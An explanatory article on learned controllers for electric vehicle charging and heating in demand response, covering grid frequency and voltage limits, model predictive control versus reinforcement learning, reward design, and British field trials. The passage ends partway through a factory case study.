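# Machine learning in control of demand response and electric vehicle charging: reliability and safety in power grids

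## What are flexible loads, and what does the grid need from them?

Grid operators have traditionally matched supply to demand by turning power stations up and down. Demand response instead changes electricity use in response to a price, a request or a control signal. It depends on flexible loads, meaning equipment that can use electricity at a different time, or use less of it, and still serve its purpose. Examples include parked electric cars, water heaters, heat pumps and home batteries. Software increasingly decides when these devices run. Some of that software is a learned controller, which means its developers fitted its forecasts or decision rule to data. Whether any such control helps or endangers a grid depends first on what the grid needs, which is largely determined by physics.

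Electric car charging is flexible because a car can be plugged in for much longer than it needs to charge. Sygensys' *Resilient Electrical Vehicle Charging* (2022), a study by a British start-up for the country's system operator, puts a typical private car's consumption at about 2,500 kWh a year and a typical home charger at 7 kW, which works out to roughly one hour of charging a day. A car that is home from six in the evening until seven the next morning can charge at any time in those thirteen hours, and its driver has little reason to care when.

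### Frequency, voltage and the limits of wires

A grid's wires store almost no electricity, so generation and consumption have to match from moment to moment. A shortfall in supply takes energy from the heavy turbines and generators that spin in step with the grid, which slows them down and lowers the frequency of the alternating current. A surplus speeds them up and raises the frequency. Frequency therefore shows the balance between supply and demand, and it is the same everywhere on a connected grid apart from brief regional differences. Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO), the public body that balances the system, aims for 50 Hz and uses its services to keep the frequency within 0.5 Hz of that target, according to its *Operability Strategy Report* (2026).

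How long there is to act depends on inertia, the energy stored in those spinning machines. A textbook relation gives the initial rate at which frequency falls:

$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\frac{f_0 \, \Delta P}{2E}$$

Here $f_0$ is the normal frequency, $\Delta P$ the sudden shortfall in power and $E$ the stored energy. NESO currently holds at least 120 GVA·s of inertia (in effect, 120 gigajoules) and puts the largest single loss it must be ready for at 1,400 MW. After a loss of that size, frequency would start to fall at about 0.29 Hz per second and would drop the whole 0.5 Hz in under two seconds if nothing responded. That time is likely to shorten, because NESO expects the largest loss to rise to 1,800 MW as bigger plants connect, and its 2025 risk assessment recommended lowering the inertia floor to 102 GVA·s. The regulator, Ofgem, was still reviewing that recommendation in March 2026. Together,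 the two changes would cut the time to little more than one second.

If frequency falls far enough, automatic equipment cuts off whole districts to save the rest of the grid, a last resort called low frequency demand disconnection. Britain's worst recent incident, on 9 August 2019, interrupted supply to over a million consumers. In 2025, three power station units failed at once. NESO judges that this would probably have caused a major frequency excursion or even disconnections without its newer frequency services and the revised protection settings on small generators.

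Voltage, loosely the electrical pressure that drives current through wires and appliances, varies from place to place. It falls along a heavily loaded cable and rises where solar panels or batteries push power back in, so one end of a street can have a voltage problem while the other has none. Voltage that is too low or too high can damage equipment or make it switch off. Operators mostly correct voltage on the transmission system with reactive power, a flow that supports voltage without delivering net energy.

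Wires and transformers also have thermal limits, because too much current overheats them. On the transmission grid, which carries bulk power over long distances, NESO monitors the flow across imaginary boundaries that divide the country. The best-known problem is in northern Scotland, where there is often more wind power than the lines south can carry. NESO then pays wind farms there to reduce output and generators further south, mostly gas-fired, to replace it. NESO's *Electricity Markets Roadmap* (2026) puts the total cost of balancing in 2025 at £2.99 billion, around 60% of it due to thermal limits.

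A local transformer has the same physical weakness on a much smaller scale and is usually monitored far less closely. It belongs to the distribution network, the local wires and transformers between the transmission grid and customers. Sygensys describes a typical British substation as serving about 100 houses, which engineers historically assumed would draw about 2 kW each, or 200 kW in total, after averaging across households' different habits. Thirty cars charging together at 7 kW would add 210 kW, roughly doubling the assumed load without a detectable change in the national grid frequency.

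The national and local grids can therefore need opposite things at the same time. On a windy night, extra charging may help NESO use surplus power but overload a transformer in a suburb. NESO reports that its instructions can already conflict with the automatic schemes that local network companies use to manage their own limits, so one side may undo what the other has just done.

### From seconds to hours

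Frequency response is the fastest service. It is an automatic change in power that counters a deviation in grid frequency within seconds, before control room staff could order it. Large batteries dominate this market in Britain, but NESO found significant participation by homes and businesses in Static Firm Frequency Response, one of its simpler products. This response triggers at a fixed threshold, when frequency falls to 49.7 Hz, and involves no machine learning.

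Over minutes, people and dispatch software take over balancing the grid. NESO's *An Introduction to Electricity System Operability* (2026) contrasts automatic response with reserve, which a control room operator calls on when needed. The main tool is the Balancing Mechanism, a market in which participants state their price for producing or consuming more or less than they had planned. Their plans become final one hour before delivery, after which NESO makes any adjustments.

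Over hours, the task is to move energy from one part of the day to another, for example by charging cars after midnight instead of at the evening peak, or heating water when solar output is high. NESO calls this within-day flexibility. Most of it comes through the wholesale market, without any instruction from the operator, and gas-fired plants, batteries and pumped storage provide much of it today. An electric car suits this job best, since delay doesn't inconvenience its driver as long as the battery is full by morning. The same car could in principle respond quickly too. Sygensys estimates that a car could swing from full charging to full discharging in under 20 milliseconds, compared with about 16 seconds for the equivalent change at a pumped hydro station.

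### Prices, requests and commands

There are three ways to get a load to change its electricity use. The mildest is pricing. Under a time-of-use tariff, electricity costs more at some hours than at others (the peak rate may be ten times the off-peak rate, according to Sygensys), and the household or its software decides how to respond. The second is a more specific request. NESO's Demand Flexibility Service, for instance, pays participants to use less at stated times and, more recently, also to use more. The third is direct control, where the customer agrees in advance to let a company switch the charger or heater remotely, within limits such as a time by which the car must be ready.

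When flexible loads respond to prices, the grid operator has to estimate the size of the response from past behaviour. Direct commands make the response more predictable, but only while the communication link works and the car is still plugged in. The two methods also overlap in practice, because a company may directly control thousands of chargers in order to respond to prices.

Four kinds of organisation matter most here:

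- The **supplier** sells electricity to the household and sets its tariff.
- The **aggregator** controls many small loads and sells or uses their combined flexibility. A supplier or a car manufacturer may also play this part.
- The **distribution operator** runs the local network and has to keep its voltages and currents within limits.
- The **system operator**, NESO in Britain, balances the whole grid and manages flows on the transmission system. It took over in 2024 from National Grid ESO, whose name appears on older studies.

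Aggregators combine small loads to meet the minimum sizes that grid services require. A single home charger draws 0.007 MW, so about fifteen must run at once to reach even the 0.1 MW entry threshold that NESO planned in 2026 for the Demand Flexibility Service. Since 2024, aggregators in Britain have also been able to trade flexibility in the wholesale market, and the government has drafted licence conditions for companies that control loads.

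Several of these parties, along with equipment in the house, may control the same charger. Sygensys reports that a few early users found an aggregator's system switching on their car's charging while the home's energy manager kept switching it off to protect the main fuse. This evidence is anecdotal, but it shows how two controllers can each work correctly and still produce a bad result together.

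A virtual power plant is a collection of small loads, batteries and generators that an aggregator coordinates so that they can take part in the market as one larger unit. In vehicle-to-grid, a parked car also sends power from its battery back to the network through a two-way charger. In peer-to-peer trading, households sell surplus electricity to one another at prices that they or their software agree on, but the power still flows over the ordinary local wires, regardless of who paid whom.

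### How much demand is flexible today

Published figures for Britain's demand-side flexibility differ by a factor of about four because they count different things. NESO, citing the government's plan for clean power, gives 2.5 GW in 2025 and a projected 10–12 GW by 2030. These figures include households and firms that respond to tariffs on their own as well as those that work through an aggregator. In March 2026, NESO counted just over 590 MW active in its own markets.

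The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Clean Flexibility Roadmap Update* (2026) gives newer figures. By July 2026, NESO had gained 170 MW of new industrial and commercial flexibility that it could dispatch, all from two large providers. In the Capacity Market, where the government pays for capacity to be available in future years, flexible demand won agreements for 2.6 GW in the latest four-year-ahead auction and 0.7 GW in the latest one-year-ahead auction. Both Capacity Market figures are discounted for expected reliability. These figures should not be added together, because the same factory or fleet of cars may appear in more than one.

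The 2.5 GW is about 4% of the winter peak of just under 60 GW, but nearly a fifth of the record low of 12.9 GW that demand on the transmission system reached in the summer of 2025. If the 2030 projection holds, the demand that software and prices can move will be almost as large as that minimum. NESO adds that its control room still has only limited visibility of this flexibility.

Metering is one reason to expect growth in flexible loads. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero reports that by mid-June 2026 more than 11.3 million smart meters, about a third of Britain's metering systems, had moved to half-hourly settlement, with the rest due by May 2027. A supplier then pays for what its customers use in each half hour, so it saves money when they shift consumption to cheaper half hours.

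In a second report for the system operator, *Resilient Electric Vehicle Charging “REV”* (2022), Sygensys used that year's forecasts to estimate that Britain's electric cars would have a combined charging capacity of over 200 GW in the late 2030s. Without smart control, the expected weekday evening peak from charging was at most 25 GW, because only about one car in eight would be charging at that moment. Engineers call this spread of charging times diversity, and networks everywhere depend on it. It arises without coordination because people come home at different times and do not charge every day. A signal that prompts millions of cars to start charging at the same minute removes this diversity.

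### Six risks from controllable charging

Loss of diversity runs through much of the REV project, for which Sygensys drew up a list of six risks from mass charging and vehicle-to-grid. The list came out of brainstorming sessions with the system operator, a distribution company and research bodies, so it rests on engineering argument rather than on recorded failures. Sygensys was also developing technology for exactly these problems. The six are:

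1. **Steps:** too many chargers switch on or off at the same moment, for example when a cheap tariff begins or a software update goes wrong (two chargers in a hundred could suffice to exceed the loss NESO now guards against).
2. **Ramps:** the same change spreads over a few minutes, as it might if drivers rushed to charge before a storm.
3. **Oscillations:** a group of chargers switches on and off repeatedly, through control systems that interact badly or through an attack.
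4. **Degraded stability:** chargers that hold their power constant draw more current when voltage falls, which can deepen the dip after a fault and make a collapse more likely.
5. **Eroded emergency defences:** lowering the voltage no longer reduces demand from such chargers, and disconnecting a district brings less relief if cars there were feeding power into the grid.
6. **Difficult restoration:** after a blackout, load returns erratically as hardware, software and communication links restart, and it may trip again or overload transformers.

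At least the first of these problems is already being observed. NESO wrote in March 2026 that it was increasingly seeing sudden, step-like changes in power flows. It attributed them to new technologies and market strategies, and expected the problem to grow.

None of the six requires machine learning. A simple timer can cause a step in demand at the start of a cheap period, and Sygensys noted in its second report that British regulations themselves contained fixed "economy" periods that could trigger one. Sygensys also lists half-hourly price changes, failed computer systems, drivers overriding their settings, and protection circuits that disconnect a charger during a disturbance as causes of synchronised action. The risks come from using any software to control many similar devices, so a fleet under a learned controller is exposed to all of them, as well as to any errors in what the controller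 has learned.

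## How does a learned controller decide when to charge a car or switch off a heater?

Two designs are common in research on car charging, according to *Forecasting what Matters* (2026), a paper on charging cars whose departure times are unknown. Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model and forecasts to plan ahead, carries out the first step, then plans again. Reinforcement learning trains a decision rule, or policy, by trying actions and rewarding good results, usually in a simulator. MPC controllers that use machine learning mostly use it for the forecasts, and a conventional optimiser still picks the charging times. In reinforcement learning, the trained policy picks them, so the quality of its choices depends heavily on what the designers chose to reward.

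### Planning with forecasts

In its simplest form, MPC for one car solves the following problem at every step:

$$\min_{P_1,\dots,P_T}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t P_t\,\Delta t \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le P_t \le P_{\max}, \quad \sum_{t=1}^{T} P_t\,\Delta t = E$$

Here $c_t$ is the price in period $t$, $P_t$ the charging power, $\Delta t$ the length of a period, $P_{\max}$ the charger's rating and $E$ the energy the car needs. $T$ is the last period before the car leaves. The optimiser finds the cheapest charging powers that deliver the energy in time, but the controller sends only $P_1$ to the charger. At the next step it measures the battery, updates its forecasts and solves the problem again.

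$T$ and $E$ are difficult to determine because drivers often don't declare them. Ruddick (2026), in *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems*, tested an MPC controller on hardware set up as four Belgian houses, each with solar panels, a home battery and a car charger. The day-ahead market had already fixed the hourly prices, but the controller had to forecast everything else. One model, made of many small decision trees, predicted household consumption and solar output for the next 24 hours from the previous 24, the time and the day of the week. Another estimated the car's departure time and final charge from past sessions that had begun at a similar hour with a similar battery level. Every 15 minutes, an optimiser chose the power for the home battery and the charger to minimise energy costs, taxes, network fees and a fee for the house's peak demand. Since the departure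 forecast could be wrong, a separate rule forced charging whenever the car would otherwise miss its target charge.

Looking ahead can also help when nobody leaves early. *Joint Price and Power MPC for Peak Power Reduction* (2025) simulated a workplace where a benchmark controller delayed charging until the cheapest tariff period, which left more charging for the site's busiest moment. The MPC controller predicted a busy day and started charging earlier. That cut the site's demand charge, which depends on its highest power draw, by about 15% and its total costs by about 4.5%.

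### One car and six prices

Suppose a car needs 14 kWh from a 7 kW charger, so it must charge for two full hours. Prices over the next six hours are 30, 25, 10, 8, 12 and 28 pence per kWh. Three of the possible plans matter here:

| Hours used | Cost if completed | Energy if the driver stays | Energy if the driver leaves after hour three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 385p | 14 kWh | 14 kWh |
| 2 and 3 | 245p | 14 kWh | 14 kWh |
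| 3 and 4 | 126p | 14 kWh | 7 kWh |

If the forecast puts departure after hour six, MPC schedules charging for hours three and four, at a cost of 126p. If the forecast puts departure after hour three, it schedules hours two and three. If the driver unexpectedly leaves after hour three under the first plan, replanning can't recover the missing hour of charge, because hour two has already passed.

Some forecast errors therefore matter much more than others. Mistaking a departure after hour five for one after hour six changes nothing, but mistaking hour three for hour four means the driver loses half the charge. For this reason, *Forecasting what Matters* trains its forecasts for their effect on the charging decision rather than for accuracy alone. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, similarly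 report that in earlier work on heating, fitting a building model purely to predict temperature improved the predictions but made the control worse.

A designer can account for uncertain departures by putting a price on missing energy. Let $q$ be the probability that the driver leaves after hour three, and $\lambda$ the penalty in pence for each kWh still missing at departure. In hour two the controller can buy 7 kWh at 25p, or hold out for hour four at 8p and risk the penalty. Buying in hour two is the better choice when

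$$25 < 8(1-q) + \lambda q, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \lambda > 8 + \frac{17}{q}.$$

If one driver in five leaves early, the penalty must exceed 93p per kWh. At 50p, which is well above the highest price in the table, the expected cost of waiting is about 185p including the penalty, against 245p for the safe plan. The controller therefore waits, and one driver in five goes home with half the charge. At 100p, the expected cost of waiting rises to about 255p, so the controller chooses the safe plan. The penalty has to be larger when early departures are rarer, and must be above 348p if only one driver in twenty leaves early.

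On electricity bills alone, the unreliable controller does better than the safe plan. It pays about 115p per session on average, less than half as much, partly because it doesn't buy all the energy the car needs. Without a penalty for undercharging, the cheapest behaviour is not to charge the car at all.

### Learning by trial and reward

In reinforcement learning, the same problem has four parts. The table lists them for the single car and for a much larger case. *Power Setpoint Tracking for Large-Scale EV Charging* (Sajedi-Hosseini, Fujisawa and colleagues, 2026) provides the larger case, a simulation of an operator that buys a profile of electricity a day ahead and then tries to follow it with up to 600 charging ports.

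| | One car | Simulated charging operator |
|---|---|---|
| State | Hour, price, energy still needed, whether the car is there | Battery levels, occupied ports, arrivals and departures, other load and the limit at each transformer, the purchased profile |
| Action | 0 or 7 kW | For each port, a fraction of the permitted current |
| Transition | The energy needed falls, the hour advances, the driver may leave | Batteries fill according to the action; traffic and other load change independently |
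| Reward | Minus the electricity cost, minus any penalty at departure | Minus the squared gap between intended and actual power, with deductions for overload and undercharged cars |

Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues write the main part of their reward as

$$r_t = -\left(\min\{P_t^{\text{set}}, P_t^{\text{pot}}\} - P_t^{\text{tot}}\right)^2$$

where $P_t^{\text{set}}$ is the power the operator bought, $P_t^{\text{pot}}$ the most that the connected cars could absorb and $P_t^{\text{tot}}$ the power they actually receive. Squaring makes one large miss worse than several small ones.

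The policy observes only part of the state. It relies on each port's status, the energy delivered since plug-in and the time elapsed, without battery levels or departure times. However, the simulator's figure for $P_t^{\text{pot}}$ excludes cars in their last 15 minutes, which gives the policy brief notice of departures that a real public charger would probably lack.

To act well now, a policy needs some idea of what comes later. A value function supplies it. $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well from then on. In the example, with a 50p penalty and one early departure in five, charging in hour two has a value of −245 and waiting has a value of about −185. The learner isn't told the one-in-five figure. It runs through many simulated sessions and corrects its estimates after each step, for instance with the Q-learning rule:

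$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a new one. The new estimate combines the reward just received with the best value available from the next state $s'$. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one, and $\gamma$, which is at most 1, sets the weight given to later rewards.

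A learner also has to try actions that may turn out badly. *Reinforcement Learning for the Design and Operation of Distribution Networks* (Pigott, 2024) describes the balance between exploring new actions and exploiting those known to work well as central to the design. To learn that delaying a charge is risky, a controller has to delay some charges and leave some drivers without enough energy. This harms nobody in a simulator. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues' policy overloaded transformers early in its training, and they conclude that such training should be done in simulation.

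A table of values works for one car and six hours, but not for 600 ports with continuously variable power. Actor-critic methods instead use two kinds of neural network. The actor proposes actions, and the critic estimates how good they are. Training adjusts the actor towards actions with higher estimates, and uses the rewards that follow to improve the critic's estimates. The charging study used soft actor-critic, which adds a bonus for varied actions so that the actor keeps exploring, and takes the lower of two critics' estimates to reduce overestimation. Each training run covered a million 15-minute steps, or more than 28 years of simulated operation.

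The study also tried to give the policy a head start by filling its memory with the actions of Round-Robin, a simple rule that charges cars in turn, and letting it learn corrections to that rule. Tests at a single site found no measurable benefit.

### What the reward leaves out

In a simulated district of 600 charging ports, the trained policy followed the purchased profile with 27% less error than Round-Robin and delivered 16% more energy. Average satisfaction, a car's charge at departure divided by the charge expected, rose from 0.959 to 0.989. Transformer overload fell from 3.59 to 0.0017 kWh a day. At a second simulated site, where 20 ports shared one 42 kW transformer with households, the policy again nearly eliminated overload and slightly raised satisfaction, but its tracking error was 22% higher than Round-Robin's.

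Other learned policies in the same comparison show how much a controller's behavior depends on the terms of its reward. At the single transformer, a learner rewarded only for tracking earned the highest tracking reward of the learned policies but overloaded the transformer on 68% of days. In the district, a learner with an overload limit but no term for serving drivers almost eliminated overload by barely charging the cars, delivering 1,269 kWh a day, about a ninth of what perfect foresight allowed. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues attribute this to how they configured the algorithm, not to the algorithm itself.

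Even with every term included, a controller can perform poorly if the weights are wrong. In shorter runs at the single-transformer site, raising a fixed penalty on overload from 100 to 2,000 in the study's units cut delivered energy from about 110 to 92 kWh a day. Overload was already close to zero at the lower setting, so drivers lost energy for no visible gain. The main policy instead adjusts its penalties during training. It raises each one while violations persist and can lower the one on undercharging once service improves. In the district, this performed no better than hand-set penalties. At the single-transformer site, it beat the original hand-set pair, but a short search found another fixed pair that served drivers better still. The main policy's advantage is that it worked at both sites with one setting and no search.

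Average satisfaction can also be high when some drivers get poor service. At the single transformer, average satisfaction was 0.985, yet 9% of cars left with less than 95% of the expected charge and about 2% with less than 80%. A fleet operator could meet its target while repeatedly failing the same few drivers, such as those who always leave early.

*Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management* (2026) found the same trade-off in a home with a car and heating. Its learned controller had a guard that overrides actions likely to break a requirement. Training and running the controller without the guard lowered the annual cost from NZ$3,273 to NZ$3,025, but charging failed its requirement on 122 days a year instead of none, and discomfort rose from about 104 hours a year to 877.

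### Heaters: comfort and rebound

A car keeps the energy it has received, but a heated house leaks it. Mulayim and colleagues tested MPC and reinforcement learning on the heat pump of an occupied 1920s house in Indiana, and both controllers used this model of the house:

$$C\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{T_m - T}{R_m} + \frac{T_{\text{out}} - T}{R_{\text{out}}} + \dot{Q}_c + \dot{Q}_e$$

$T$ is the indoor temperature, $T_m$ the temperature of the building's heavy materials and $T_{\text{out}}$ the outdoor temperature. $R_m$ and $R_{\text{out}}$ are resistances to heat flow, and $C$ is the heat needed to warm the house by one degree. $\dot{Q}_c$ is the heating and $\dot{Q}_e$ is the heat from sunlight, people and appliances.

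Based on rough estimates from the values fitted for the MPC controller, the house needs about 9 kW of heat to stay at 20 °C when it is 0 °C outside, ignoring sunlight and people. An hour without heating would cool it by about 1.3 °C, and returning to 20 °C within the next hour would take nearly 17 kW, some 80% more than usual. This extra demand is the rebound, and it cancels most of the energy saved during the interruption. If the heat pump cannot supply that much heat, a resistive backup heater may start, which uses more electricity for the same warmth. A controller can reduce the rebound by heating beforehand or by spreading the recovery over several hours. On a mild day in the Indiana test, the reinforcement-learning controller kept the backup heater off by raising the thermostat in two stages after the cooler night.

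A heating controller needs a price for discomfort, just as the controller in the car example needs one for missing energy. The MPC controller minimised the sum of the energy cost, a charge for peak power and a discomfort cost for each degree-hour away from the occupants' preferred temperature. Every 12 hours, the software tried several discomfort prices and chose the lowest that kept the predicted share of dissatisfied people below 10%. It then raised that price slightly for the day and cut it sharply for the night. The reinforcement-learning controller used a fixed price of $3 per degree-hour in its reward. It kept the house at 18.3 °C on average, compared with 19.1 °C under MPC and a preferred average of 19.5 °C.

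The occupants reported discomfort three times during the month of reinforcement learning. One report came on the second day, while the controller was still adapting. On the other two occasions, the house was at 18 °C, the temperature the occupants had scheduled for that time. Even a perfectly tuned penalty for deviating from the schedule would not have reflected this discomfort, because the schedule was an imperfect measure of comfort.

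### One controller or many

A fleet can have one central controller, several layers of control or a separate policy for each device. The 600-port policy is a central controller that applies the same small neural network to every port and combines the results by transformer. It therefore has 117,634 adjustable parameters whether the site has 20 ports or 600. A central controller can weigh one car's needs against another's directly, but it needs timely data from every charger. In the single-transformer tests, a 15-minute delay in the port data raised the share of days with an overload from 0.6% to 22.6%.

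Hierarchical control divides decisions between layers. In Pigott's simulated neighbourhood, a reinforcement-learning agent sets the electricity price and an MPC controller in each home responds to it. The aggregator receives only the homes' demand, while details such as occupancy and indoor temperature stay within each home. In another arrangement, the upper layer manages the combined flexibility of a whole fleet without scheduling each car. The survey *Resource-Oriented Optimization of Electric Vehicle Systems* (2025) describes a learning method that estimates this flexibility online.

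In multi-agent control, each charger or household has its own policy. This reduces the need to send all data to one place, but makes learning harder because the result of an action depends on the other agents, whose policies are also changing. For example, a charger may learn that electricity is cheap and demand is low at 2 a.m. just as its neighbours learn the same, and their combined charging then raises demand at that hour. Training the agents together with a shared reward eases this problem but requires some central coordination.

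Learned controllers often combine layers with multiple agents, as *Optimizing Electric Bus Charging Scheduling with Uncertainties Using Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) did for a bus fleet. In one simulated example, an optimisation-based schedule kept three buses charging through an expensive hour in the early evening, while the learned policy adapted better to changing prices.

*The impact of large-scale EV charging on the real-time operation* (2025), a review, found no comprehensive comparison of central, decentralised, hierarchical and predictive control in real-time use, so it is hard to say which works best. Jin (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid*, lists scaling safe reinforcement learning to large power systems as an open problem.

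### How the designs compare

MPC tends to perform better in simulations when the future is easy to predict. *Comparative Evaluation of MILP, MPC, and Reinforcement Learning for Commercial Battery Dispatch* (2026) gave its MPC controller only a persistence forecast, which assumes that recent conditions will continue, and the controller still achieved 99.2% of the saving possible with perfect foresight. But the tariff had just two price levels, and the battery was stationary, so it was always available. Cars are a harder test because they come and go. In *CONSENT* (2026), a study of cars that can also supply a building, an MPC variant came within 2% of the perfect-foresight cost and left no car short of charge. It cost less than the other practical methods tested, including reinforcement learning.

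Poor forecasts can undo this. For home batteries, *Averaging favors MPC* (2025) found that MPC with realistic forecasts could cost more than simple rules, largely because it wore out the battery faster. In the home with the guard, a worse forecast raised discomfort under MPC from 103 to 1,443 hours a year but barely changed the cost. The learned controllers' results hardly changed, because they used the forecast as only one of several inputs and the guard acted on the measured temperature. This supports combining a policy with a guard more than it supports reinforcement learning by itself.

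Measurements on real equipment are much scarcer. Ruddick compared four controllers over 48 usable days: model predictive control (MPC), reinforcement learning, small decision trees and the default rules common in many devices, which charge the car at once and use the home battery to absorb surplus solar power. Reinforcement learning was clearly worse than the other three, which had similar costs. It imported 992 kWh from the grid, against 595 kWh under the default rules. This was a severe test, because each learner had only 12 days in its house after pre-training on three months of data. In an earlier simulation that Ruddick cites, a learner needed about 19 weeks to come close to MPC. The reward also left out the cost of peak power, which was included in the final comparison.

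In the Indiana house, model predictive control (MPC) cut weather-adjusted energy use by 18.1% and reinforcement learning cut it by 20.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Part of the saving came from keeping the house cooler. After Mulayim and colleagues corrected for indoor temperature, the savings were 11.3% for MPC and 8.0% for reinforcement learning, again with no clear difference. The two controllers ran in different winters, with 23 usable days each. They were also similar, because the reinforcement-learning controller contained an MPC planner and learned the planner's model and weights.

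The model predictive control (MPC) and reinforcement learning controllers in Indiana each needed about a month of past measurements. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that setting up another house would take nine engineer-days for MPC and six for reinforcement learning. Each total includes four days for sensors and connections. The two methods differ more at public chargers, where MPC needs departure times and energy requirements that operators rarely have. The policy of Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues doesn't need this information in operation, but training it still requires a simulator that records how full each car's battery was when the car left.

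MPC does most of its computation during operation, while reinforcement learning does most of it beforehand, in training. The 600-port policy took about 23 hours to train and then 2.3 milliseconds per decision. *Hierarchical Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Boundary for Spatio-Temporal Vehicle-to-Grid Scheduling* (2026) argues that the computational burden of MPC on large networks favours learned policies. But speed alone is a weak argument when decisions are 15 minutes apart, since the perfect-foresight benchmark for the 600 ports optimised an entire day in 0.18 seconds on average. Uncertainty and detailed network physics would slow the optimisation, but not knowing the future looks like the more serious obstacle at that scale.

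An engineer can check an MPC controller's forecasts, constraints and costs separately, whereas a neural policy consists of thousands of numbers with no individual meaning. Learned rules can still be easy to read. Ruddick's decision trees came from a search through a million candidates per training run, yet the result for one house fits in a few lines. The home battery charges when the price is near the day's minimum and otherwise follows the solar surplus. The car charges fast if the home battery is nearly full and more slowly otherwise, with the lowest power after 15:30.

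A physical model inside a learned controller also makes some mistakes visible. In Indiana, the parameter for solar heating drifted below zero during online learning, which implied that sunshine cooled the house. The controller still saved energy, so its performance alone would not have revealed the error.

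## How well do these controllers work outside simulation?

The largest field trials of flexible loads have tested conventional automation in tens of thousands of homes, and they show how much flexibility a fleet delivers. Tests of reinforcement learning on real equipment are far smaller, often covering one building. They show how a learned policy performs outside its simulator.

### CrowdFlex

CrowdFlex is a NESO research project that ran trials in 2024 and 2025 with OVO, an energy supplier, and Ohme, which manages charging for customers of many suppliers. In its car trials, NESO called events in which the companies' software charged plugged-in cars more than usual ("turn-up") or less ("turn-down"). NESO's *CrowdFlex report* (2025) on the summer trial describes OVO's software as an optimiser that rearranged each car's charging in the four hours between the notice and the event. Ohme simply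 carried out the instructions. Neither used reinforcement learning to pick charging times, so any machine learning was probably in the forecasts.

The summer trial ran from July to September 2025, with 60 events of up to two hours and 28,753 participants in the final analysis. Volunteers received payments for plugging in more often. Each company also chose similar customers from outside the trial and split them at random into two control groups. The software dispatched one group during events without paying it and left the other out. Cars in the second group could still follow wholesale prices, so the comparison measures only what the events added.

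| Average charging power during events, kW per participant | Not dispatched | Dispatched | Dispatched and paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| OVO, turn-up | 0.412 | 0.569 | 0.695–0.709 |
| OVO, turn-down | 0.158 | 0.121 | 0.114–0.123 |
| Ohme, turn-up | 0.432 | 0.476 | 0.613–0.649 |
| Ohme, turn-down | 0.164 | 0.085 | 0.075–0.097 |

Dispatch alone raised charging by 38% at OVO and 10% at Ohme during turn-up events, and cut it by about 24% at OVO and about 48% at Ohme during turn-down events. These are measured results, and the random split between the two control groups makes them fairly reliable. But the changes per car were small. OVO's software added about 0.15 kW per participant, roughly 2% of a 7 kW charger's rating, and removed about 0.04 kW. At those rates, adding 100 MW of demand would take around 650,000 cars, and removing 100 MW would take around 2.6 million. Most cars are not charging at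 any given moment, and OVO already steered charging away from expensive hours, which left little to cut when NESO asked for a reduction.

Payments increased weekly plug-in sessions by 23–25% at OVO and 32–37% at Ohme. They also raised charging in turn-up events by a further 20–21% at OVO and 29–36% at Ohme over dispatch alone, but had no detectable effect on charging in turn-down events. This comparison is weaker because only the paid drivers had volunteered. At Ohme, the control customers' app settings already differed from those of the paid drivers before the company sent any prompts.

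Payments had a larger effect in the previous winter's trial. NESO's *CrowdFlex Report* (2025) covers 375 events from that trial and found that payments reduced charging during turn-down events by about 38% at OVO and 18% at Ohme, compared with unpaid customers. The event schedules and control groups also differed, so season may not fully explain the difference. Still, a forecast based on the winter result would have badly overestimated the effect of payments on turn-down in summer.

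CrowdFlex also tested flexibility without automatic control. In three randomised trials, OVO offered about 107,000 customers rewards for changing their household consumption themselves. According to NESO's summary of the trials, *CrowdFlex* (2025), households used 8–20% more electricity than the control group when asked to increase consumption and 1–5% less when asked to reduce it.

The project used machine learning for forecasting. NESO's *CrowdFlex* (2026), the modelling report, describes two models trained on data from 609 events. One predicts how much flexibility is available, and the other predicts how much will arrive after a request. Both use gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, and give a range of outcomes rather than a single number. They are meant to inform control room staff and do not operate chargers. They beat a naïve forecast in almost every test,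 but that forecast was easy to beat because it ignored the time, the place and the weather.

### Two trials in the Balancing Mechanism

ESO and Octopus Energy's *Powerloop* (2023) reports on a vehicle-to-grid trial with 135 households that leased Nissan Leafs. Octopus's Kraken platform optimised each car's schedule around the charge and departure time its driver had set. On two nights in 2022, the trial tested whether ESO's control room could use the cars. This test used real cars, with less than 1 MW of combined capacity, but a test version of the Balancing Mechanism. It showed that control room instructions could change the cars' charging and discharging while still respecting drivers' preferences. Two nights are too few to estimate how often such a system would fail, and the trial did not test reinforcement learning.

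Octopus also reported that drivers saved up to £180 a year compared with ordinary smart charging, or £840 compared with unmanaged charging on a flat tariff. However, a scheduler can save drivers money and still be hard for the grid control room to predict.

In September 2023, Octopus entered part of its managed car fleet in the live Balancing Mechanism as a 3 MW unit. The fleet responded within two minutes on average and missed its instructed power level by an average of 12%, counting both over- and under-delivery, according to NESO's *Trial of Small Aggregated Assets BMU in the Balancing Mechanism*. Octopus's forecasts of the unit's consumption were about as accurate as those of the best tenth of wind farms in the market. NESO called the forecasting methods "basic", and replacing fixed demand profiles with recent consumption data improved the forecasts considerably. The trial had no control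 group, and its report describes no learned charging policy.

### A learned policy in a factory

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) examines a learned policy that controlled the high-temperature heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt, Germany. The network has a boiler, a controllable heat store and two gas-fired units that produce both heat and electricity. The engineers trained the policy in a simulator calibrated with measurements from the plant. Every three minutes, the policy chose whether to run each unit and whether to charge or discharge the store. If the temperature in a separate buffer tank left its permitted range, the plant's ordinary rules took over until the temperature returned to that range.

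| | Simulation, rules | Simulation, learned policy | Factory, rules | Factory, learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost, cents per kWh | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
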